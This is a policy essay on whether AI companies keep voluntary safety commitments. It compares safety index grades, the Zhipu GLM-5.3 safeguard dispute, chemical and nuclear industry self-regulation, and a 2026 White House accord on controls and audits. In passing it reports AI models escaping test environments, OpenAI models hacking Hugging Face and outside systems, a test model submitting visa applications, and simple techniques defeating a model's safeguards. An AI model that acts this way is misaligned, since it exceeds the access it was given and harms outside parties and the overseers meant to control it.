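| Company | Overall grade | Signed the Seoul commitments | Published a framework |
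|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | D− | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | No | No |
| xAI | F | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | No | No |
| Mistral AI | F | Yes | No |

No company scored above C+, as in the previous edition. Grades were lowest for existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), where the best was D+.

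The grades measure the quality of a company's practices, so a company can keep its promises and still get a low grade. For example, xAI published a framework, as it had promised, but received a lower grade than Alibaba, which had never signed. The reviewers found that xAI's framework did not connect crossing a danger threshold to a decision about release.

OpenAI's testing has a smaller gap of the same kind. The White House commitments call for outside experts to help test models before major public releases. OpenAI had the broadest testing of the nine companies, but it told the institute that outsiders finished testing its model only after staff had used it widely inside the company for some time. That timing is consistent with a promise about public releases, but it does not address dangers that arise earlier, such as models escaping from test environments, as happened in 2026.

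The index has two weaknesses as evidence of whether companies keep their promises. First, its 37 indicators include answering the institute's own survey and endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence, which no company had promised to do. Second, the institute cannot verify what companies tell it, so it assumes that their official reports are true. It did not try to assess how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this. Even the best independent ratings therefore don't show what the zeros in the White House study meant.

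### Disputed claims

Some companies say they have kept a promise when outsiders think they have not. Meta said it had met the White House commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models' abilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues gave Meta no credit for this because they counted only information beyond what was publicly available.

Wang and colleagues' reading fits the commitment better than Meta's, because the commitment also covered attempts to get around safeguards, and a company can't safely publish every method that works. Meta's reading is still possible, since the commitment asked companies to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments".

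Salesforce runs a programme that pays outsiders who report flaws, and it claimed credit for this. Wang and colleagues gave it no point because Salesforce did not say whether the programme covered its AI systems, as the commitment required.

A more serious dispute concerns Zhipu's model GLM-5.3, which can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Zhipu said when it announced the model in August 2026 that it had trained GLM-5.3 to refuse malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). It also delayed releasing the weights, citing safety as a reason, which a researcher at Concordia AI thought no Chinese lab had publicly done before.

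In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Zhipu had released the model without meaningful safeguards. In their simulated tests, simple techniques defeated the model's protections between 64% and 100% of the time, but did not work on Claude models with safeguards.

Both accounts may be accurate, since Zhipu could have added several protections that don't work well. Fasano and colleagues published their findings through Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and benefits from the comparison. But Zhipu has released GLM-5.3's weights, so other researchers can repeat the tests without relying on either company.

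It is much harder to say whether the release broke Zhipu's Seoul commitments. Those commitments let each company choose its own danger thresholds, and Zhipu has never published any. Zhipu broke its promise to publish a framework, which makes its other promises harder to check.

### Whether companies keep the promises that pay

Companies seem better at keeping promises that help their business. All 16 companies in the White House study reported what their models could do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since customers want to know. All but Apple also said what people should not use their models for. Only five published the results of safety evaluations, and only OpenAI and Anthropic tested for all the dangers that the commitments listed. A company can publish its safety results in the same document that describes its models' abilities, so a lack of opportunity doesn't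 explain the difference.

Protecting model weights looks like an exception. The weights are among a company's most valuable property, so it has strong reasons to guard them from theft, yet this commitment had the lowest score. This is probably because companies benefit from good security but not from describing it publicly. The White House study measures what companies disclose, so it is better evidence of which promises they benefit from publicizing than of which they benefit from keeping.

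Companies can give up far more by keeping a promise to hold back than by keeping a promise to report. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the Future of Life Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. According to the institute, all four had also reversed their earlier bans on military uses of their models by 2026 and were seeking defence work.

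But Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is good evidence that a company will sometimes keep a promise against its commercial interest. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, so it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract.

Anthropic later had trouble showing that it had kept to its limits. According to the institute, journalists asked Amodei about the company's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision. If the company doesn't know how a customer used its model, it has little basis for saying that the customer respected those limits.

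### Promises that nobody can check

A company can keep a promise without having given anyone else a reason to rely on it. In the assurance game described earlier, a company should be careful only if it is more than 67% sure that its rival will be careful too. A company that puts the chance at 60% races, because a bare promise from the rival gives it no reason to raise that estimate. If the rival keeps its promise and is careful, the rival gets the worst result in the game.

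Even an imperfect check can change this. Suppose that an outside test passes every careful company and half of the careless ones. If the rival passes, the chance that it is careful rises to:

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 75%

That is enough to make the company careful too. The public benefits in a similar way. Lo Re points out that a public commitment lets others question someone who falls short, but they can do this only if they can find out about the failure.

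When nobody can check whether a company keeps a promise, the company gets no more credit for spending heavily on it than for spending nothing. Even a well-meaning company therefore has a reason to favor work that outsiders can see. Over time, this may draw companies away from the work that would prevent the most harm.

Companies may break a promise even when outsiders can check it. Anyone can see which eight companies have not published a framework, but the Seoul commitments include no penalty for them. Rivals at least know not to rely on those eight companies' promises.

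A company could let an independent reviewer inspect its security in confidence and publish only the conclusion. If rivals trusted the reviewer, this would give them some assurance without helping thieves. So far there are few such reviewers. The Future of Life Institute's experts found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered to pay the outsiders who tested their models.

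## Whether an association of companies can do the work of law

An association could supply the independent reviewers that most AI companies lack. Its members could also agree on common rules, inspect one another and expel companies that broke the rules, without waiting for a law. Two American industries, chemicals and nuclear power, set up such associations after an accident at one company turned the public against the others. Chemical companies that joined cut pollution no faster than those that stayed out, but the nuclear association seems to have made power plants considerably safer.

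### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Other chemical companies suffered too, because most Americans did not distinguish among chemical companies. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes on matters such as pollution, workers' safety and emergencies. Every member of the association had to adopt it.

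The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. One code required companies to keep reducing their waste, and King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check the result. A member of the association's board described the approach as a velvet glove without an iron fist. The association's policy was to remove members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled anyone for this when King and Lenox wrote.

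Scholars disagreed about whether such a programme could work. Many economists expected companies to join to improve their reputations and then make little effort. Others thought members would improve without the threat of punishment, because executives with poor records would be embarrassed in front of their peers, managers would adopt new values, and weaker companies would learn from stronger ones. Lo Re's account of how an ethical community helps its members relies on similar pressures.

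King and Lenox tested these predictions with the toxic emissions reports that federal law requires factories to file. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, and gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals. For each facility, they estimated what a plant of its size in its part of the industry would normally emit, then measured how far the facility's emissions were above or below that level.

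The companies that joined the programme tended to be larger and better known than the others, and to pollute more for their type of business. They then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was small, at 0.045 a year against a standard deviation of about 0.4 in yearly changes, and it was not statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. They are more confident that the programme did not help than that it did harm.

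Before 1990, members of the association and other companies were cutting their emissions at similar rates. Afterwards, the average non-member's yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, and the average member's by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed critics' attention towards companies outside it. Membership could also act as a "smoke screen" that made careful and careless members look alike.

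These results are hard to interpret because companies chose whether to join. A company that found pollution especially hard to reduce might have joined to get help, which would make the programme look less effective than it was. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) addresses this by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant being studied. An earlier draft of the paper gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local officials make Dow clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company. If Dow then joins, its Louisiana plant is counted as a member's plant for reasons unrelated to conditions in Louisiana.

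A study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants whose owners had not joined. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of that decline.

The method assumes that what Dow learns in New Jersey does not help it clean up Louisiana. If it did help, the programme would look better than it was, so an error in this assumption could not easily explain a rise in pollution. The size of the rise is less certain. The draft, which used 2,735 plants and measured pollution per employee, found no effect on average and a rise of 7% to 9% in air pollution in some analyses. Neither version of the paper found that the programme made the average member's plant cleaner. Economists disagree about voluntary pollution programmes in general, and Vidovic, Khanna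 and Delgado (2013) cite other work that found some of them quite effective.

Responsible Care may have done more to prevent accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants and found that members' safety improved. A likely explanation is that an explosion destroys a company's own plant and may kill its own workers, while steady emissions mostly harm the neighbours. An AI catastrophe would be sudden and visible, like an explosion, but most of the damage would fall on outsiders, as with steady emissions.

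From 2005 the association required every participant to be certified by an independent third party, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with helping the programme achieve its promise. So a voluntary body can correct itself, though in this case it took sixteen years. A certifier can confirm only that a company follows the codes, and following them reduces pollution only as far as they require.

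### Inspectors from other power plants

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. Joseph Rees's account of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the companies' belief that one more serious accident, at any company's plant, could end the industry.

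INPO sends teams to inspect each plant, usually for about two weeks. The teams include experienced staff from other companies, who watch the crews at work and can recognise a badly run control room. INPO then rates the plant. It keeps the ratings from the public, but its president presented them to the chief executives of all the member companies at their annual meeting. An executive with a poor rating therefore had to face colleagues who knew that an accident at his plant could lead to theirs being shut down.

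A poor rating also costs money. The companies' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers only INPO members and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Federal rules require plants to carry property insurance, so a company that INPO expelled would have trouble staying in business.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, backs up INPO. Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the commission then inspected the plant and shut it down.

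Rees concluded that INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The number of emergency reactor shutdowns did fall steeply in the 1980s, but it is hard to say how much INPO contributed, because the commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Every company joined INPO at about the same time, so there were no non-members to compare them with, a problem that Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in concentrated industries generally. INPO's inspectors also missed severe damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, as did the commission. In 2002, workers there found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

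### What happened at Peach Bottom

Rees's most revealing case is Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania owned by the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO's inspectors criticised the plant repeatedly during the 1980s and took their concerns to senior managers, who changed little. Peer pressure failed even though it was at its strongest here, since the executives knew what their colleagues thought of the plant.

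In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down. The company drew up a recovery plan. INPO's president, Zack Pate, thought the plan blamed the operators too much and the company's executives too little, and he said so in a severe letter to the company's board in January 1988. The company's chairman and its president soon left. The plant restarted in 1989.

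The commission could close the plant, which INPO had no power to do. INPO could tell the directors, with the authority of the rest of the industry, that their own executives were the problem, and the commission could not easily have done that. But INPO's advice had little effect until the plant was already losing money every day. Without the commission, the company could probably have kept ignoring INPO for longer. The people living near the plant knew nothing of INPO's criticisms because its reports were confidential.

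A confidential reviewer of AI companies could have the same problem. It might tell a company's executives about serious weaknesses in how the company protects its model weights, and they might do nothing. The reviewer would then need someone else to tell.

### How AI companies compare

King and Lenox suspect that an industry can regulate itself only when "informed outsiders" can impose sanctions. Outsiders are less likely to use the rules against a competitor, and they need to be informed because otherwise a bad company can hide among good ones. The two industries also differed in other ways that may have mattered.

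| | Chemical companies before 2005 | Nuclear companies | Frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | About 180 | A few dozen | Six in the Frontier Model Forum |
| Competition between them | Strong | Weak in INPO's early years | Very strong |
| Who checks | Each company checks itself | Inspectors from INPO and other companies | Each company, or testers it chooses |
| What expulsion costs | Standing in the industry | Insurance that a plant needs | Little |
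| The state's role | Enforces pollution laws but not the codes | Licenses plants and can close them | Some states penalise companies for breaking their own frameworks |

The AI companies' biggest advantage is that their group is small, because six companies can watch each other more easily than 180 can. But the group may not stay small, and it leaves out serious competitors. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which almost equalled the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If an American association enforced strict rules, its members could lose customers to companies like Moonshot.

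The nuclear companies did not have this problem because, when they founded INPO, most of them sold electricity in their own territories at prices that state officials approved. A company that spent more on safety did not lose customers to one that spent less, and it could share what it learned without helping a rival. In terms of the games described earlier, the companies had little to gain from racing, so they mainly needed assurance. But an AI company can gain a great deal by releasing its model first. If a company gains 1 by racing while its rivals are careful, as in the prisoner's dilemma above, the threat of expulsion deters it only if it values membership at more than 1.

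AI companies also have less of a shared fate than the chemical companies, whose trouble was that the public could not tell them apart. A major AI disaster would probably bring strict rules for all AI companies, which gives each a reason to worry about the others. But a smaller accident at one company could help its rivals if customers switched to them. Anthropic in particular has tried to be known as the safer company, so it benefits when the public can distinguish between AI companies.

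Companies may share a strong interest in something other than safety. King and Lenox observe that chemical companies were protecting their common reputation, which they could do by cutting pollution or by improving how people saw them. Fishermen who share a fishing ground do not have that choice, because overfishing reduces their catch whatever anyone thinks of them. An AI association that existed to calm the public could succeed without making any model safer.

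AI companies could inspect each other's models. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Elon Musk called in September for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies to test each other's models before release. Rivals would know better than most outsiders where to look for faults. However, an AI company could delay a rival's release by failing its model, whereas an engineer from one power company gained nothing by failing another's plant.

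Outsiders could measure the effect of Responsible Care only because a law had forced members and non-members alike to report emissions from every factory. King and Lenox say that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no comparable public record, so members of an AI association could do worse on safety than non-members for years before anyone found out.

The most serious difference from nuclear power is that nobody in the United States licenses frontier models. An AI association that gave up on a member could publish its findings, or tell California if the member had broken its own safety framework, but no agency has the power to close a laboratory as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed Peach Bottom. Other governments' testers are not offering to fill this role. Britain's AI Security Institute writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier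 AI development* (2026) that it wants to help develop good practice and is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

*Policing pollution*, a study for Australia's Criminology Research Council, suggests why coercion matters even when most companies are willing to comply. It describes the classic solution to free-rider problems as coercion that everyone has agreed to, because the majority may comply voluntarily only if someone forces the free riders to comply too.

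### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023) lists the forum's aims, which include promoting safety research, standards and independent evaluations, and developing best practices. In 2025 the members also agreed to share information about flaws in their models, threats to them and worrying new abilities.

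Sharing information is useful, and INPO does a lot of it. If one company finds a trick that gets past its safeguards, the others can check whether it works on their models too. But the forum does not inspect or rate its members, and it cannot order a company to delay a release. A company that left would lose the shared information but could keep selling its models.

Forum members have a better record on the White House commitments than non-members, but this is weak evidence that the forum improves its members' conduct. As with Responsible Care, the difference could come from which companies choose to join.

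### The standards body that Hassabis proposed

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

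Industry would mostly fund the new body, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would set benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models, whatever their country of origin and whether or not their weights were public. At first, companies would voluntarily share these models with the body up to 30 days before release, and it would test them for abilities such as cyberattack and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the situation were serious enough.

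Hassabis saw that companies that helped design the tests could train their models to pass them, so he wanted the body to eventually develop secret tests of its own. He was less demanding about timing, since "up to" 30 days could mean a few days. A company that had already announced a release date would be under pressure to dispute or play down the testers' findings.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts Hassabis's plan with those of two other heads of leading companies. Amodei proposed a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, and Altman proposed an international forum led by the United States. Still, Kahn reports that Altman and Musk both called Hassabis's proposal thoughtful. He also cites a Bloomberg report that the Trump administration was considering such a body, supervised by the SEC.

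That plan stalled. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. Gold (2026) reported in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had advised Trump against the idea. In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

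Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan reports that its standards would cover how to test models before release, report safety incidents and certify outside auditors. The reports do not explain what it could do to a company that ignored its standards. The White House accord of the same month is also voluntary. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes the accord as a path towards self-regulation.

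### What the financial model depends on

The comparison with FINRA leaves out the two features that give FINRA its power. The law generally requires brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to it, so expulsion puts a firm out of that business. FINRA also answers to the SEC, which approves its rules and can review its penalties. Congress allowed brokers to form such associations in 1938 and made membership compulsory only in 1983, but by the 1960s the SEC was directly regulating firms that had not joined.

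Google, OpenAI and Anthropic cannot make membership compulsory by themselves, so Meta could decline to join and a member that failed a test could resign. Antitrust law may also limit the penalties members can impose on one another, as King and Lenox say it often does when companies in an industry break a joint agreement. Amodei wants the government to waive antitrust rules for this purpose, but Gomez objects to companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver", as Huamani and Chan report. A public supervisor would help with both problems, since it could approve penalties and hear complaints from smaller companies.

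Even with a supervisor and compulsory membership, FINRA is not a clear success. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. Kahn also cites the consulting firm SLCG, which studied the first year that FINRA could label high-risk brokers as "restricted". FINRA didn't apply the label to any firm, although SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises law firms in securities disputes, so it may be inclined to find fault, but its count came from public records that others can check.

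There is still a reasonable case for keeping some distance from the government. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standards and audits over a regulator that the White House controls. Recent events support his worry. The director of the federal centre that tests AI models resigned in July after about three months. Kahn writes that the administration had replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic. An industry body could also hire engineers and revise its tests faster than most agencies.

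These are good reasons to let a private body do the testing, but weaker reasons to leave it without public authority behind it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" on their own, and that companies must be required to fix the faults testers find. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, understood why Hassabis would start with voluntary testing but insisted on a precise plan for making it mandatory. The companies' September plan is further from meeting that demand than Hassabis's July plan was.

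Compulsory testing for the American market would cover foreign companies that wanted American customers, and other countries might rely on the results, the way many drug regulators rely on American results. But Kahn points out that a government building a model for its own military would have no reason to submit it.

### How close these come to Kant's ethical community

INPO comes closest to Kant's ethical community in the way its members treat one another. Engineers from one company question another company's crews about a standard they all claim to share, and Rees thought this had given the industry a morality of its own. But a company can't leave INPO without risking its insurance, and the regulator may hear about a plant that INPO's advice has failed to improve. Kant ruled out threats in the ethical community, so he would presumably have counted this part of INPO's work as closer to law.

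INPO's success is therefore poor evidence of what a purely voluntary union can achieve, though this is no criticism of INPO, whose purpose is to prevent accidents. FINRA is even further from Kant's idea, because brokers who deal with the public have little choice about joining.

Companies are freer to join and quit Responsible Care and the Frontier Model Forum, as Kant required of his community. But he wanted only moral motives to hold that community together, and both associations fall short of this. Chemical companies wanted to repair their reputation, and AI companies also have commercial reasons to cooperate. Kant's community must also be open to everyone, while the forum's six members are all American companies.

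The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would resemble Kant's voluntary league of states more than his ethical community, because it would be a pact between powerful agents with nobody above them to enforce it. Unlike Kant's states, the three companies have a government that could enforce the pact, and according to Stan they originally wanted federal oversight of the new body.

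## The "morally binding" accord of September 2026

In the same month that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic decided to go ahead with their own standards body, they joined Meta, Nvidia and xAI in signing a simpler agreement with President Trump. Its title is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, but Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026).

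The accord tests voluntary commitments under unusually good conditions. The signatories disagree about how dangerous AI is, as The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports, but they all accepted the same text. The president also signed it, and a series of accidents had just given the companies a reason to take it seriously.

### How the accord came about

In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* links the White House meeting to that hack and similar incidents. Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed incidents by September, and Amodei and other AI leaders had called for slower development. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, Trump was also worried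 that communities across the country were opposing new data centres, which was a problem for his party in the November midterm elections.

The idea for the accord came from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, as Gold first reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (2026). According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, it grew out of a conversation between Zuckerberg and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg discussed the idea with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, then circulated a draft before a White House lunch on 29 September, where the executives agreed to it. Huang and administration officials helped shape the text.

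Zuckerberg had distanced Meta from the calls for a slowdown, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard note in *Read the deal* (2026). The accord's four main commitments do not include a slowdown.

### One principle and four layers

The text fills one page, and the signatures are on a second. It opens with the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Companies that train and deploy frontier models should then set up four layers of controls and audits:

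1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, during training and deployment. They cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or accessing technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
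3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors. It also makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, as Mascellino reports.

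The accord calls for the internal audits that Stelling and colleagues found missing from most companies' safety frameworks. But unlike the Seoul commitments, the accord does not require a company, in any of its four layers, to set a threshold or hold back a model.

The layers might have helped at OpenAI. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. According to Duball, the Times had seen company emails in which executives called for faster testing, and the testing then went ahead without adequate security checks. Under the accord, the team that found such a problem would report to a committee of directors, which would make the warning harder for executives to ignore.

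This would work only if the directors were willing to overrule the executives. At Peach Bottom, the board acted only after the regulator had shut the plant down.

### What Trump meant by "morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies "understand that they have to self-police", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). He seems to have meant that the signatories had accepted a duty they would enforce themselves. Earlier that day, he had promised the government would not limit AI's development. The White House announced no means of enforcing the accord.

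According to Duball, Trump also justified leaving the companies to police themselves by saying that their models are so complex that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." Although developers know their own models best, the accord's third layer relies on outsiders to judge whether the controls on those models work, so the signatories must think that outsiders can do at least part of the job.

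He also compared the accord to a constitution and called it "a form of protection". But a constitution sets up institutions that can settle disputes and binds people who voted against it, and the accord does neither. "Morally binding" is the more accurate description, because the accord, like Kant's laws of virtue, relies on people to keep it without coercion.

It is less clear whom the accord binds. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for his company, but a successor might not feel bound by Brockman's word. The duty could belong to OpenAI itself, as List and Pettit's view of groups would allow, but then it will last only if the company builds it into its procedures. The four layers are procedures of this kind, so they matter more than the signatures.

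### The task force and the December deadlines

The accord set no timetable. Trump had suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and in October a government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October. That gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force and helps run its working group on the accord.

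On 3 December, the task force and the six signatories agreed on dates for carrying out the accord. xAI is now part of SpaceX, so SpaceX attended in its place. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates:

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
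| 31 December 2026 | Announced a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance, if possible |

The last item is only an aim. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by then, so a company could still say it had tried even if its committee never met.

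The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no set date to finish their work. The task force's 120 days will end less than two weeks after the last deadline, so it may have to decide how the government should handle AI before any auditor has reported whether the companies' controls work.

Still, the deadlines are an improvement. Under the original accord, a company could have put off hiring an auditor indefinitely without breaking its word. From January, anyone can ask each company who its auditor is and where its roadmap is. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor as saying that the December meeting "adds heft" to the accord.

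### Supporters and critics

Zuckerberg said the companies wanted to give customers and the American people confidence that the technology works as intended. He said the accord was a start and not "the only thing that we will ever do". Sundar Pichai of Google called the moment "historic and consequential". Huang argued that safety does not conflict with innovation, because safety is how a company earns trust.

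Some support came from outside the companies. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord is an attempt to balance regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety. This is reasonable because researchers are still working out how to control the most capable models, and a detailed rule could commit companies to a method that later fails. The accord specifies who should check the controls but not what the controls should be. Londono, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, called it "in many ways a positive step" that left some questions unanswered.

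Critics doubted that companies would police themselves well. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, was sceptical of trusting the companies so much when their models had recently hacked outsiders and the consequences would grow as models improved. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers could reduce the dangers. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of what the accord calls for or had promised to.

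The signing left open whether the accord should substitute for law temporarily or permanently. Amodei signed but told reporters that it was only "a start" and that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu writes that he treated the accord as mission accomplished. The text fits both views because it says only that it "may make sense" to turn the four steps into law over time.

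Wheeler's objection is the most useful of these, because readers can check it against the text.

### Who defines "safe"

At least for now, each company decides for itself what counts as safe. The opening principle could mean this, or it could mean that a company must answer for any harm its models cause. The four layers fit the first meaning better, because the internal team and the outside auditor both check whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do.

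Suppose one company designs a filter to stop 99% of requests for help with a weapon, and another designs one to stop 80%. If both filters perform as designed, both companies pass, although the second filter lets through twenty times as large a share of the dangerous requests it receives. The accord would give the auditor no grounds to object to the weaker filter. The minimum standards due in January might help, but the White House calls them "internal" standards, which suggests that each company will write its own.

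The companies' regular meetings could eventually produce a common standard. Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Such a body could correct the weakness Wheeler identifies if its standards applied to every signatory. But people outside the industry would still have no say in how much risk they have to accept.

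### Who checks

The accord provides for three checks, and the company chooses who carries out at least two of them, since it appoints the internal team and hires the auditor. Companies in many industries pay their own auditors, so this isn't a fatal flaw, but an auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. The four layers also do not specify how much access the auditor gets or who decides whether an auditor is independent. Auditors at one company might work inside its offices with access to unreleased models, as Amodei has proposed, while those at another might read only documents the company selected.

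The board committee's independence depends on who chooses the directors, and Anthropic and OpenAI arrange this very differently. Two committees with the same duties under the accord could therefore differ greatly in their willingness to confront a chief executive.

### Who learns the result

Zuckerberg said that the companies' own boards would "independently review the reports that come from the auditors". None of the four layers provides for sharing those reports with the government, other signatories or the public.

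This limits how much the accord can reassure companies, because an outside test can persuade a company to hold back only if the company learns that its rival has passed. The company will know that its rival has hired an auditor, but that doesn't show the rival is careful, since careless signatories will have hired one too.

The accord also doesn't require auditors to tell anyone outside the company about a serious problem, whereas INPO could take its concerns about a nuclear plant to the regulator.

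Emil Michael, a defence official and one of the task force's vice chairs, is to build a system through which AI companies give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards). This should help officials respond quickly, but they would learn of a weakness only after a control had failed, whereas an audit might have found it beforehand.

### What follows a breach

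If an auditor finds a problem, the board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes it. If the committee does nothing, the accord provides no further step or penalty.

The task force's leaders used stronger language in October, warning AI companies that late notification, inadequate corrections and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. However, according to a White House account cited by Stan, the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

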